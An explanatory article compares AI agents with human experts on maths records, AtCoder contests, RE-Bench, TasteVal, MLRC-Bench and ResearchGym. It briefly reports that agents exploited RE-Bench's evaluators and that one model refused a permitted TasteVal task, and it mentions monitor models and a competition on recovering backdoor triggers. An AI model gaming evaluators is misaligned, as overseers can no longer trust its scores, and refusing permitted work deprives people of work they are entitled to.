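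Whole-number scores also make ties more likely, even when the record is far from the proven limit. The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593, while the best proven upper limit is 868. To beat 593, an agent has to fit in a whole extra sphere, so a search that almost manages this still ends in a tie.

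Ties on a continuous score are better evidence that a record is optimal. Agents with different models and harnesses have reached 2.635983 for packing 26 circles, which suggests that no better packing exists or that any better one is very hard to find. But the agents use similar optimisation methods, so they could all be missing the same better packing. Agents that search the web as they work, such as the one in *EvoDuet* (2026), could also tie by copying published coordinates.

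Slow progress is much weaker evidence that a record is close to optimal. In 2026, there seemed to be little room left for improvement on the second autocorrelation inequality, yet the best score was well short of its limit. For the first inequality, the table of records gives a proven lower limit of 1.2802 and provisionally lists 1.292, so the current record of 1.502862 could be almost optimal or more than 10% too high. One good function is enough to lower the record, but raising the limit takes a proof that covers every possible function. AlphaEvolve searches only for examples, while *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) applies AI to the proven limits.

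## Programming contests with no perfect score: ALE-Bench and AtCoder

Unlike a mathematical record, a contest ranking shows how an agent compares with ordinary contestants as well as the best one. ALE-Bench takes its rankings from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest (AHC), a series that the Japanese company AtCoder has run since March 2021. A heuristic is a method for finding a good solution when finding the best one would take too long.

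Each contest has one new problem, which may involve routing, planning or controlling several robots at once. Roughly 1,000 people compete, some of whom solve optimisation problems for a living. Short contests last about four hours and long ones one to two weeks. Contestants can keep submitting better programs until the time runs out.

### From a program to a score

The delivery problem described earlier comes from a short contest. Each test case has 1,000 orders, and the program has two seconds to choose 50 of them and plan a tour. A tour of length T earns

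100,000,000 / (1,000 + T)

points, rounded to a whole number. A tour of length 4,000 therefore earns 20,000 points, and one of length 3,900 earns 20,408. The contestant's score is the sum over 100 test cases, but a program that fails on even one of them scores zero overall.

Some contests use relative scores instead, so a program's total depends on who else took part. One divides a program's score on each test case by the highest score anyone got on that case. Another counts only the program's rank on each case.

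Contestants can't see the test inputs, but AtCoder gives them a tool that generates similar ones for practice. In long contests, the final ranking comes from a new, larger set of hidden inputs. In short contests, the tests used for the live leaderboard also determine the final ranking.

### How ALE-Bench works

Imajuku and colleagues, a team from AtCoder and the Tokyo company Sakana AI, built ALE-Bench from 40 contests held up to April 2025, of which 23 were short and 17 long. The agent gets the problem statement, the input generator and a close copy of AtCoder's testing environment. It can test as many programs as it likes but may submit only one for grading. The benchmark then converts the result in three steps:

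1. It runs the program on the contest's original hidden inputs and finds the rank that the score would have earned among the human contestants.
2. It converts the rank into a "performance", which usually lies between 0 and 3500. AtCoder calculates performances with a method similar to the Elo ratings used in chess, so the same rank is worth more against a stronger field.
3. It combines the performances from all the problems into an average and a rating, which AtCoder also uses to rank people.

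The researchers first asked 22 language models for a program and let them try again only if it failed to run properly, up to five attempts in total. In a second experiment, four models revised their programs for four hours, receiving test scores after each attempt. The researchers also tested their own agent, ALE-Agent, on a "lite" set of ten relatively difficult problems, again for four hours each.

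| Model or agent | Problems | Short contests | Long contests | All | Share at 2000 or above | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, no revision | 40 | 1116 | 946 | 1044 | 0% | $0.73 |
| o4-mini, no revision | 40 | 866 | 808 | 841 | 0% | $0.04 |
| o4-mini, four hours | 40 | 1677 | 1307 | 1520 | 15% | $7.17 |
| o4-mini, same runs, lite set only | 10 | 1449 | 1373 | 1411 | 0% | $7.22 |
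| ALE-Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 2285 | 1474 | 1879 | 30% | $100.33 |
| Human average | – | 1252 | 1257 | 1260 | 8.5% | – |

Without revision, even the best model, o3, was below the human average. Four hours of revision raised o4-mini's average by 679 points, putting it in the top 22.3% of AtCoder's users.

ALE-Agent adds two things to this loop. First, its prompts contain expert advice on standard techniques such as simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a solution and sometimes accepts a worse one so that the search doesn't get stuck early. It accepts worse solutions less often as the search goes on. Second, the agent keeps many programs, picks the most promising one and asks the model for 30 different revisions of it at once.

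Without either addition, the agent averaged 1167. The advice and extra rounds of correction raised this to 1264, and the wider search raised it to 1879. However, the wider search also cost nine times as much, so the gain could come as much from more attempts as from how the agent organises them.

These contests were public before the models' release, so a model might have seen solutions in training. Imajuku and colleagues found no notable drop in performance on contests held after a model's training data ended. An AHC organiser read the 12 programs that reached a performance of 2000 or more in the revision experiment and found none that closely resembled a human submission.

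The conditions still differed from a real contest. Agents could use unlimited computing power while writing their programs, although the final programs ran on the same type of processor as AtCoder's. But human contestants could watch the live leaderboard, where a sudden jump in someone's score can be a sign of a better approach.

### Strong in short contests, weaker in long ones

ALE-Agent's average was 811 points higher in short contests than in long ones, and o4-mini's was 370 points higher. Imajuku and colleagues attribute this to the number of programs agents can try. In four hours, o4-mini wrote more than 100 programs for a problem and ALE-Agent wrote about 1,000, whereas a person may have time for only a few approaches. In a long contest, people can work out more sophisticated solutions, which were harder for agents to match.

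But in the long contests, the people also had between 199 and 367 hours, while the agents stopped after four, although ALE-Bench's rules would have let them use the full time. The gap therefore doesn't show that agents are worse at long projects when both sides have the same time. One logged o4-mini run made large gains well into its four hours, so more time might have helped.

The agents did best on problems where a particular technique, such as simulated annealing, works well. A model can write this kind of program quickly, then use its remaining attempts to make it faster or try different kinds of random change.

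### A high rating with few first places

After four hours of revision, o4-mini's rating across the 40 problems was 2104, which put it in the top 11.8% of active users. This is much better than its rank by average performance, because AtCoder's rating rewards high results and barely penalises low ones. AtCoder does this so that people don't skip contests in which they expect to do badly.

The distribution of o4-mini's results was very different from that of people with similar ratings:

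| | 2400 or above | 1600 or above |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% |
| People rated 2050 to 2150 | 4.0% | 56.2% |
| People rated 1600 to 1700 | – | 33.9% |

o4-mini had about as many excellent results as people with its rating but far fewer good ones. Its rating depended heavily on a few problems. On the ten lite problems, where it never reached 2000, the same runs gave a rating of 1386, which is in the top 48.2%. Its average fell much less, from 1520 to 1411. Imajuku and colleagues recommend comparing AI systems by their average and the distribution of their results.

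Neither number measures how often an agent comes first. Coming first against 1,000 people takes a performance well above 2400, which o4-mini reached on only two of the 40 problems. Its win rate against the best contestant would therefore be at most 5%.

Two agents with very different results can have the same average performance. An agent with a performance of 1900 in each of ten contests would win none of them, but its average would be about as high as ALE-Agent's, which was in the top 6.8%. Another agent could have the same average by winning three of the contests with performances of 3200 and having performances of only about 1340 in the other seven.

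### Live contests in 2025

In a live contest, the problem is new to everyone, so an agent can't have seen a solution in training. ALE-Agent entered one in May 2025 and placed 21st out of 1,000 participants, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*.

The AtCoder World Tour Finals are much harder to win, because AtCoder invites only the top 12 contestants of the previous year. The heuristic final on 16 July 2025 lasted ten hours and had a single problem, "Group Commands and Wall Planning" (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, 2025). OpenAI, which sponsored the event, also entered a model.

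OpenAI's model worked without human help for the full ten hours. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* describes how it started strongly, lost the lead and regained it, before Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked at OpenAI, overtook it at the last moment. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) puts Dębiak's final score about 9.5% above the model's.

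That percentage depends on the scoring formula, so it's hard to tell from it how much better Dębiak's program was. In the delivery problem, for instance, shortening a tour of 4,000 by 10% raises the score by 8.7%. The ranking is easier to interpret. OpenAI's model lost to the best human but beat the other 11 finalists.

AtCoder limited all competitors to identical hardware, according to *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* (2025). This makes the comparison fair in how the submitted programs were run, but it is unclear how much computing power OpenAI used to run the model that wrote its entries.

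ALE-Agent won its first contest, the four-hour AHC058, on 14 December 2025. Sakana AI reports that the agent finished ahead of 804 people. The problem was to plan 500 steps of production in a factory where some machines make apples and others make more machines. The agent made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, about 20 a minute. The total cost was about $1,300.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, expected contestants to draft an overall plan and then refine it with simulated annealing. ALE-Agent did both, but its annealing could also rebuild large parts of the plan, so it was less likely to get stuck with a poor overall strategy. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the AHC and is one of ALE-Bench's creators, notes that the human runner-up, known as yosupo, also used such large changes. ALE-Agent's advantage seems to have come from how it rebuilt the plan.

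Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models because a good first draft depends on insights from experiments. The agent's logs didn't contain those insights, and Nochide thinks people still did better on that part. In this view, the agent won because it tried an enormous number of variations and found an annealing method that Nochide hadn't anticipated.

ALE-Agent won one contest, but its results in all its live contests gave it a rating of 2592, which would place it 66th among active users.

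### OpenAI's win in July 2026

The next World Tour Finals took place in Tokyo in July 2026, and OpenAI again competed in an exhibition match. The heuristic final now lasted two days, and AtCoder offered an extra 600,000 yen to any human who beat the AI and came first. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) profiles 12 finalists, not including Dębiak, with ratings between 2904 and 3332. Even the lowest-rated was more than 300 points above ALE-Agent's December rating.

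OpenAI's system came first. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had chosen a problem designed to help humans succeed, and quotes Dębiak as saying the system had "completely demolished human competitors". Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

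That estimate is rough but easier to interpret than a percentage of an arbitrary score. It also suggests that the difference between short and long contests had narrowed by mid-2026, at least for the strongest system. Two days is still much shorter than the one to two weeks of a long AHC.

The amount of computing power is again unclear. OpenAI also won the final for exact problems the next day. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, says that the system in that final consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small harness that let it use more computing power, with no internet access. The system in the heuristic final was probably similar.

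OpenAI's system may also have had more time to work than the human contestants. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), nobody could submit programs between 22:00 on the first day and 08:00 on the second. If the system kept working overnight, it had up to ten more hours than a contestant who slept.

In their October 2026 paper on FrontierCS 2, Mang and colleagues still describe agents as below the top humans in these contests. The July result shows this was no longer true of the strongest system on at least one problem. It may still be true of most agents, or of average performance over many contests, since each final has only one problem, which can favour either humans or agents.

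### Who counts as human in these contests

The human field has also changed, because many contestants now have access to AI. Until August 2026, AtCoder broadly allowed them to use it for ideas and writing code. They could not let it improve a program automatically in a loop, which is how ALE-Agent works, so Sakana AI needed special permission to enter its agent. Some of the 804 people the agent beat in December may therefore have used AI, though not in such a loop.

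This rule became hard to apply. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) notes that some ordinary chat services now test and improve a program repeatedly after a single standard request. AtCoder was also concerned that contestants who could pay for better models would have an advantage (*Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs*, 2026).

Since 29 August 2026, AtCoder has banned generative AI from short contests, except for translation and some simple code completion. It plans to split long contests into a human-only division and a division where it assumes contestants use AI. Rankings from the human-only contests should be a better measure of human performance than rankings from the period just before these changes, when an unknown share of contestants had help from AI.

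## Experts and agents on the same task: RE-Bench and TasteVal

Contest organisers don't choose who takes part, and they have little control over how long people work or whether they use AI. Benchmark designers can control all of this if they recruit experts themselves and give them the same task as the agent. This is expensive, so these benchmarks have few tasks and few people.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used this design for RE-Bench, which it released in November 2024. Human experts made eight-hour attempts at the benchmark's seven open-ended problems in AI research and development. To put all seven on a common scale, METR gave each problem's starting solution a score of 0 and its reference solution a score of 1. A solution that improves on the reference scores above 1.

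### How the lead changed with the time budget

On RE-Bench, agents outscored the experts when both had little time but fell behind when both had more. Both groups' scores rose with time and then flattened, but the agents' scores flattened sooner, so the experts overtook them.

A note by METR (2026) still treats this as the usual pattern for most tasks, but adds that it could change. Cunningham (2026) makes a similar argument about money in *Expenditure on Agents*. He thinks agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, so spending on them solves many problems cheaply and then quickly stops helping.

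If the two curves cross, the crossing point can serve as a measure of ability. METR (2026) calls it the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. METR tested this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimates that each further 1% improvement there costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder reports that some agents had horizons in the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 for all the human work on the speedrun. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models had overtaken both by the autumn.

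### Is it fair to keep the best of many short attempts?

An agent whose score has stopped rising gains little from more time in the same run and may do better by starting over. Eight hours is enough for one eight-hour run, or for sixteen half-hour runs of which only the best counts. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast episode with METR's Neev Parikh, describes this approach on RE-Bench. Keeping the best of several independent runs considerably improved the agents' results relative to people's, but the agents still didn't reach the level of the top experts.

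Pooling can make a large difference even if no single run gets better. Suppose that an agent has a 10% chance of beating an expert's score in each half-hour run. The chance that at least one of sixteen independent runs beats it is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81.

The agent would then usually win, although nine out of ten of its runs lose.

This comparison is fair for someone who only wants a good solution. The total time is the same, and agents have a real advantage in being able to start afresh, whereas people can't forget their first attempt. But it is a poor comparison of the quality of a typical attempt, because it compares the best of sixteen agent runs with one attempt by one person. A fairer test of quality would pool people's attempts too, comparing the best of four eight-hour attempts with the best result from 32 hours of agent runs.

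Pooling also requires a way to identify the best run without using the held-out tests. Choosing the run with the highest visible score can favour a lucky result, as on CO-Bench.

### How TasteVal works

Tasks like RE-Bench's require both deciding which experiments to run and writing the code to run them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure only the first skill, which it calls experimental taste. It compares 20 language models released between 2023 and 2026 with 24 human experts.

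TasteVal has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn haven't released, because future models could otherwise see them in training. The tasks include choosing training data for language models, training the models, predicting human preferences, and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn do publish one task that they left out of the benchmark:

- **The problem.** Choose training text amounting to 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages.
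- **What stays fixed.** The training program and the small model it trains are the same for everyone, although some settings can change.
- **The score.** The evaluator measures how well the trained model predicts unseen text in each language and averages the nine results equally.

Equal weights make the task harder because the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. Giving each language the same share of the training text, about 55.5 million tokens, would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. A participant has to find out whether the repetition helps or whether part of Zulu's share is better used for other languages.

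In each run, the Researcher, either a human expert or the model under evaluation, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, an agent that always uses Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Coder isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. Two more models act as monitors. One rejects descriptions that are too vague or that dictate the code, and the other checks that the Coder's reports contain no research advice and no scores from the held-out tests.

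A run ends after 40 hours of computation on a single H100, an Nvidia AI processor, or after 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Time spent thinking counts only towards the 120-hour limit. No human runs and only 1.3% of model runs reached that limit.

At least two experts with directly related research experience attempted each TasteVal task. Before starting, they spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, and they weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each model made six runs per task. TasteVal's main comparison is between the average result of those runs and the best expert attempt, which is harder to beat than a typical expert's.

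### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the compute multiplier, which shows how efficiently a Researcher uses the H100. If the best expert reaches a final score of 1 after the full 40 hours and the agent reaches it after 20, the agent needed half the compute, so its multiplier is 40/20 = 2x.

When the agent loses, the calculation runs the other way. If the expert passed the agent's final score after only 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25x. In general, the comparison takes place at the weaker side's final score:

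- If the agent wins, the multiplier is 40 divided by the hours it took to reach the expert's final score.
- If the agent loses, the multiplier is the hours the expert took to reach the agent's final score, divided by 40.

To combine runs and tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn use the geometric mean, in which a 4x and a 0.25x average out to 1x.

This measure misses some differences among the strongest and weakest agents. An agent that passes the expert's final score after 20 hours gets 2x whether it then stops improving or goes on to a far better solution. All agents that fail to match the expert's first submission get the same multiplier.

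To reduce this problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date: GPT-4, the human experts (to whom they assign the release date of Opus 4.8) or Claude Opus 5.0. They then convert the result into a multiple of the experts' efficiency. If a new model were 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 were twice as efficient as the experts, the new model would get 3x. The multipliers of the newest models are therefore partly estimates from a chain of comparisons.

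A second measure, the performance multiplier, rescales the final score so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. This is similar to RE-Bench's scale, except that the upper reference point is a person's result. The multiplier does not take into account how fast the agent was.

### The best model's lead over the experts

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest compute multiplier, 2.3x (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The table shows this and selected other results.

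| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
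| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in this table whose whole interval lies above 1. The three models just below it have higher estimates than the experts, but the data don't rule out that these models are somewhat worse.

The intervals are wide mainly because there are few tasks and a model's multipliers on them often differ by orders of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn don't give a separate score for each task, so there is no exact win rate to compare with those of other benchmarks. On the four tasks they plot, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at a lower cost. It refused to work on one of the eight tasks, so its average covers seven, and it could still have lost to the experts on the other three. For example, multipliers of 8x on four tasks and 0.44x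 on three would also average 2.3x.

Unlike on RE-Bench, the models kept their lead as the time budget grew. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every run had stopped earlier, and Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0x and 2.4x for all budgets from 10 hours up. They see no clear sign that the experts would have overtaken the models with more than 40 hours. However, the experts knew they had 40 hours and may have used the early ones to prepare. Experts with a 10-hour limit might have worked differently and done better in that time.

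Experts and agents had equal computing budgets, but an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, while a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. One expert attempt cost as much as about 32 runs, so a comparison at equal cost would probably have favoured the agent more.

Extra thinking also helps, and the H100 budget doesn't limit it. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58x at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29x at its highest, so the same model can be below or above the experts. A modified harness that made it keep thinking between experiments seemed to raise its efficiency by another 38%, although the interval for that gain includes zero.

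Working through a Coder could have put either side at a disadvantage. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80x when it did its own coding and 0.84x through the Coder, so the arrangement doesn't seem to hold back models. The experts had no comparable test. The monitor rejected 5.6 of their descriptions per run but only 0.5 of Opus 5.5's, mostly because the experts had left out details. Rejections used no H100 time and became rarer as the experts got used to the system, but they suggest people found this way of working less natural.

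Jaffe and Sherburn also checked for submissions that broke the rules to get a higher score, because agents had exploited the evaluators on RE-Bench. They found none among the final submissions of the top four models.

### Doubling every 3.0 months or every 14.6 months

Jaffe and Sherburn find that the best models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14.0 months before that. The performance multiplier, which comes from the same runs, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8 months), with no significant acceleration.

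The two results are compatible because scores rise more and more slowly as a run goes on. In the made-up example below, an expert reaches a score of 1.0 after 40 hours, and the newer of two agents does everything twice as fast as the older one.

| Hours of compute | Older agent's score | Newer agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The older agent matches the expert after 20 hours, so its compute multiplier is 2x. The newer one needs only 10 hours, so its multiplier is 4x. Although the multiplier has doubled, the final score has risen by just 9%, from 1.1 to 1.2, because the curve is so flat at this point.

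The real figures follow this pattern. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold and the performance multiplier 1.63-fold. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, both much further below the experts, the compute multiplier rose fourfold and the performance multiplier 2.4-fold. A given percentage gain in score therefore corresponded to a larger gain in efficiency as models approached and passed the experts' level. Part of the acceleration since December 2025 may come from this change rather than from faster progress in research ability.

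The compute multiplier is more useful for estimating how much faster a laboratory could reach a given result, and the performance multiplier for estimating how much better its result would be after the same experiments. METR (2026) notes that the spending needed to reach one fixed score fully describes a model's ability only if each new generation cuts the cost of every score by the same factor. There is some reason to think that newer models gain most at high spending, where they reach scores that older models couldn't.

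The choice of measure can change forecasts substantially. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues and also applies to research at leading laboratories, which use far more than one processor.

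### How the experts and the models worked

The experts ran more experiments than the agents, and smaller ones. They proposed 49 per run on average, usually with a single change in each, while Opus 5.5 proposed 24. Fable 5.1 often bundled several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea partway through.

The strongest experts were also better at telling real improvements from luck. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, these experts first measured how much the score varied when only the random seed changed. They later ignored any single-run gain smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, so it had less basis for deciding whether a small gain was real.

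Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how much they departed from published work. None of these had a main component that was new to the literature, nor did any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known components, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed the structure of a known component. A model's labels may be unreliable in borderline cases, but the results suggest that 40 hours on one processor mostly reward choosing and combining known methods well.

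The tasks also have clear, fast scoring, which real research often lacks. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote versions that withheld the scoring rule and the validation data, so the model had to work out what to measure. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, though with only four tasks the drop isn't statistically significant. The experts had the normal version and might also have done worse without a score, so 0.54x is a lower bound on the model's multiplier against experts under equal conditions.

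### People helped by different models

RE-Bench and TasteVal compare people against agents, though researchers increasingly work with agents. The obvious experiment is to compare people who use AI with people who don't, but METR has found this difficult. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many software developers declined to join a study METR began in August 2025 because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who took part were probably those whom AI helped least, so the study likely underestimated AI's benefits.

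METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot with a different design, in which every participant gets AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. It gave them all the same task, making a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and eight hours of active work to do it. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 8/4.4 ≈ 1.8x.

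This is the same kind of calculation as the compute multiplier, with human working hours instead of H100 hours. It has the same limitation, since a speed-up of 1.8x doesn't show how much faster the final programs were. The 1.8x is measured against people with an older model, so it can't be compared with Opus 5.5's 2.3x, which is measured against experts who designed their experiments without AI.

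## Inventing machine-learning methods: MLRC-Bench, ResearchGym and InnovationEval

On TasteVal, neither the experts nor the models submitted anything whose main component was new to the literature. Three other benchmarks use a harder human reference, a method that won a research competition or was published in a paper. The human work already exists, so the benchmark's designers don't have to pay experts to repeat it. But an agent given hours or days is then compared with the best entry in a whole competition, or with a research project that is known to have succeeded.

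### Turning competitions into tasks

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-BENCH*, made tasks from seven competitions that machine-learning conferences and workshops held between 2022 and 2024. The competitions asked for new methods to:

- merge several language models into one
- recover hidden trigger phrases that make a model write malicious code
- find and label actions in videos
- predict rainfall from satellite images
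- make a model forget part of its training data
- recommend the next product to an online shopper
- learn new categories of image from a few examples

The researchers left out competitions that an entrant could win with a standard algorithm or brute-force tuning, and those without public code and data. For each of the seven competitions they kept, they rewrote the official starter code in a common format and included a simple working baseline. The agent may change only the folder that holds the method. It can read the evaluator but can't see the held-out tests.

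A run lasts up to five hours, or ten for rainfall. The harness saves a copy of the code after every change, and the researchers run the held-out tests on the copy with the best development score. Where they couldn't use the competition's own test set, they split the development data and also ran the winning entry on the new split if it was available.

### The share of the gap closed

The competitions measure different things, so Zhang and colleagues convert every result to the share of the gap between the baseline and the winner that the agent closed:

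share of gap closed = (agent − baseline) / (top human − baseline).

The baseline scores 0% and the top human scores 100%. An agent wins if it scores above 100%, and its score is negative if it makes the baseline worse.

For rainfall, set the baseline's score to 100. The best run with Google's Gemini-exp-1206 improved on the baseline by 91.4%, which gives 191.4, and the top human entry improved on it by 212.0%, which gives 312.0. The share is

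(191.4 − 100) / (312.0 − 100) = 91.4 / 212.0 ≈ 43.1%.

The agent nearly doubled the baseline's score and still closed less than half of the gap.

The formula also works when lower is better, because both differences change sign. In a 2026 test by the company Prime Intellect, agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. They start from 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed human record is 2,600. An agent that got down to 2,945 steps would have closed half of the gap. But the result depends on the baseline. A public leaderboard had accepted the same starting method at 3,250 steps, and Prime Intellect's own verification rule raised this to 3,290. Measured from 3,250, the same agent would have closed 47% of the gap.

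### No wins in seven competitions

Zhang and colleagues ran five models from late 2024 and early 2025 in the same harness. The table shows the share of the gap that three of these models closed in the best of eight runs.

| Task | Gemini-exp-1206 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 43.1% | 14.6% | 47.5% |
| Trigger phrases | 12.9% | 39.9% | 10.4% |
| Forgetting data | 5.6% | −94.7% | −18.0% |
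| Merging models | 5.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Product recommendation | 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Actions in videos | −0.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Learning from few images | −1.1% | −4.9% | −4.9% |
| Average | 9.3% | −5.2% | 5.4% |

Gemini had the highest average of the five models, 9.3%, and two-thirds of that came from the rainfall task. Its average on the other six tasks was 3.7%. The rainfall task may also have needed the least invention, since Zhang and colleagues think similar solutions were easy to find online.

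Claude came last on average because of one task. The top human had improved on the baseline for forgetting data by only 61.9%, so Claude's method, which scored 58.6% below that baseline, received −94.7% under the formula. Averaging the percentage improvements over the baselines instead puts Claude first with 31.9%, ahead of Gemini with 25.0%. Every model had zero wins, whichever formula is used.

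Giving agents better ideas didn't reliably help. When the researchers gave GPT-4o ideas from top entrants' reports and leading papers, its average fell from 5.4% to 3.5%, while ideas from an AI system built on OpenAI's o1 raised it to 7.1%. In a second analysis, which counted a run as successful if it closed at least 5% of the gap, human ideas made it more likely that at least one of several runs succeeded. The two analyses are hard to reconcile, but in both the agents stayed far behind the people whose ideas they were given.

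Some of the losses may come from coding errors. On the model-merging task, the agent with o3-mini replaced the baseline's mean of the models' parameters with the median, and its score fell slightly. The task merges only two models, and the median of two numbers equals their mean, so the two methods should have tied. But the agent used PyTorch, a machine-learning library whose median function returns the lower of two middle values, so its program was probably taking the smaller parameter every time. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that the score fell because medians are statistically less stable.

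Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a language model can recognise a good idea. They had o1 read each solution and rate it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity, rigour and innovativeness. The correlation between innovativeness and the actual score was −0.06, so solutions that o1 rated as more innovative did no better than the rest. Most solutions scored close to the baseline, which left little difference for any judge to predict. Still, the agents generally did worse than the baseline on the objective measures but often received favourable ratings from o1, so a benchmark that relied on such ratings would have made them look much better than they were.

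### Removing the method from a paper

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) use published papers instead of competitions. They started with 1,387 papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025, narrowed them to 90 with a language model and simple filters, and chose five by hand.

The benchmark's creators deleted each paper's method from its code but kept the data, the evaluation scripts and the earlier methods the paper had used for comparison. They then temporarily restored the method to check that it still produced roughly the published scores. The agent receives the stripped code, a description of the research goal and a table of results with a blank row for its own method. It can search the web, but only for material from before October 2024, and the harness blocks 160 web addresses connected with the papers.

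Each task therefore has two thresholds. The baseline is the strongest earlier method, which the agent has in its folder, and the human reference is the authors' own method.

The main agent used GPT-5 and made three runs on each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. The table shows its best run on the main part of each task. The last two columns are calculated from the printed scores.

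| Task and measure | Baseline | Authors | Agent's best | Agent ÷ authors | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones (accuracy) | 86.75 | 88.01 | 80.42 | 91% | −502% |
| Splitting materials-science text into units (macro-F1) | 84.40 | 85.35 | 41.85 | 49% | −4,479% |
| Finding the caption for an image (recall) | 60.65 | 63.35 | 58.95 | 93% | −63% |
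| Finding the image for a caption (recall) | 69.9 | 70.3 | 70.0 | 99.6% | +25% |
| Explaining time-series predictions (CPD, version A) | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.589 | 127% | +940% |
| Explaining time-series predictions (CPD, version Z) | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.525 | 87% | −166% |
| Generating practice data for reinforcement learning (return) | 3,395 | 4,102 | 1,407 | 34% | −281% |

Garikaparthi and colleagues report the agent's score divided by the authors' score, which can make a poor result look good. On the first task, the agent reached 91% of the authors' accuracy, but submitting the baseline unchanged would have reached 99%.

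The share of the gap closed shows this failure clearly, but it becomes extreme when the authors' improvement was small, so an average of such figures would mean very little. On the materials task, the authors had improved on the baseline by less than one point, so the agent's loss of about 43 points is scored as −4,479%.

Only 1 of 15 runs improved on the baseline. The agent completed 26.5% of the 39 sub-tasks, most of which repeat an experiment on another dataset or in another setting.

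### The run that beat an ICML spotlight paper

The one successful run also beat the method in *TIMING*, a paper that the machine-learning conference ICML selected as a spotlight in 2025. The method explains a prediction about a time series, such as a medical recording, by ranking its points by how much they influenced the prediction. The score, CPD, adds up how much the prediction changes as the evaluator replaces the top-ranked points. Version A replaces them with an average value and version Z with zeros.

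The agent beat the authors by 27% on version A but lost to them by 13% on version Z, where it also scored below the baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues average the two ratios, which puts the agent 7.2% above the authors and 11.5% above the baseline. If a win had required a better score on both versions, there would have been no wins on ResearchGym.

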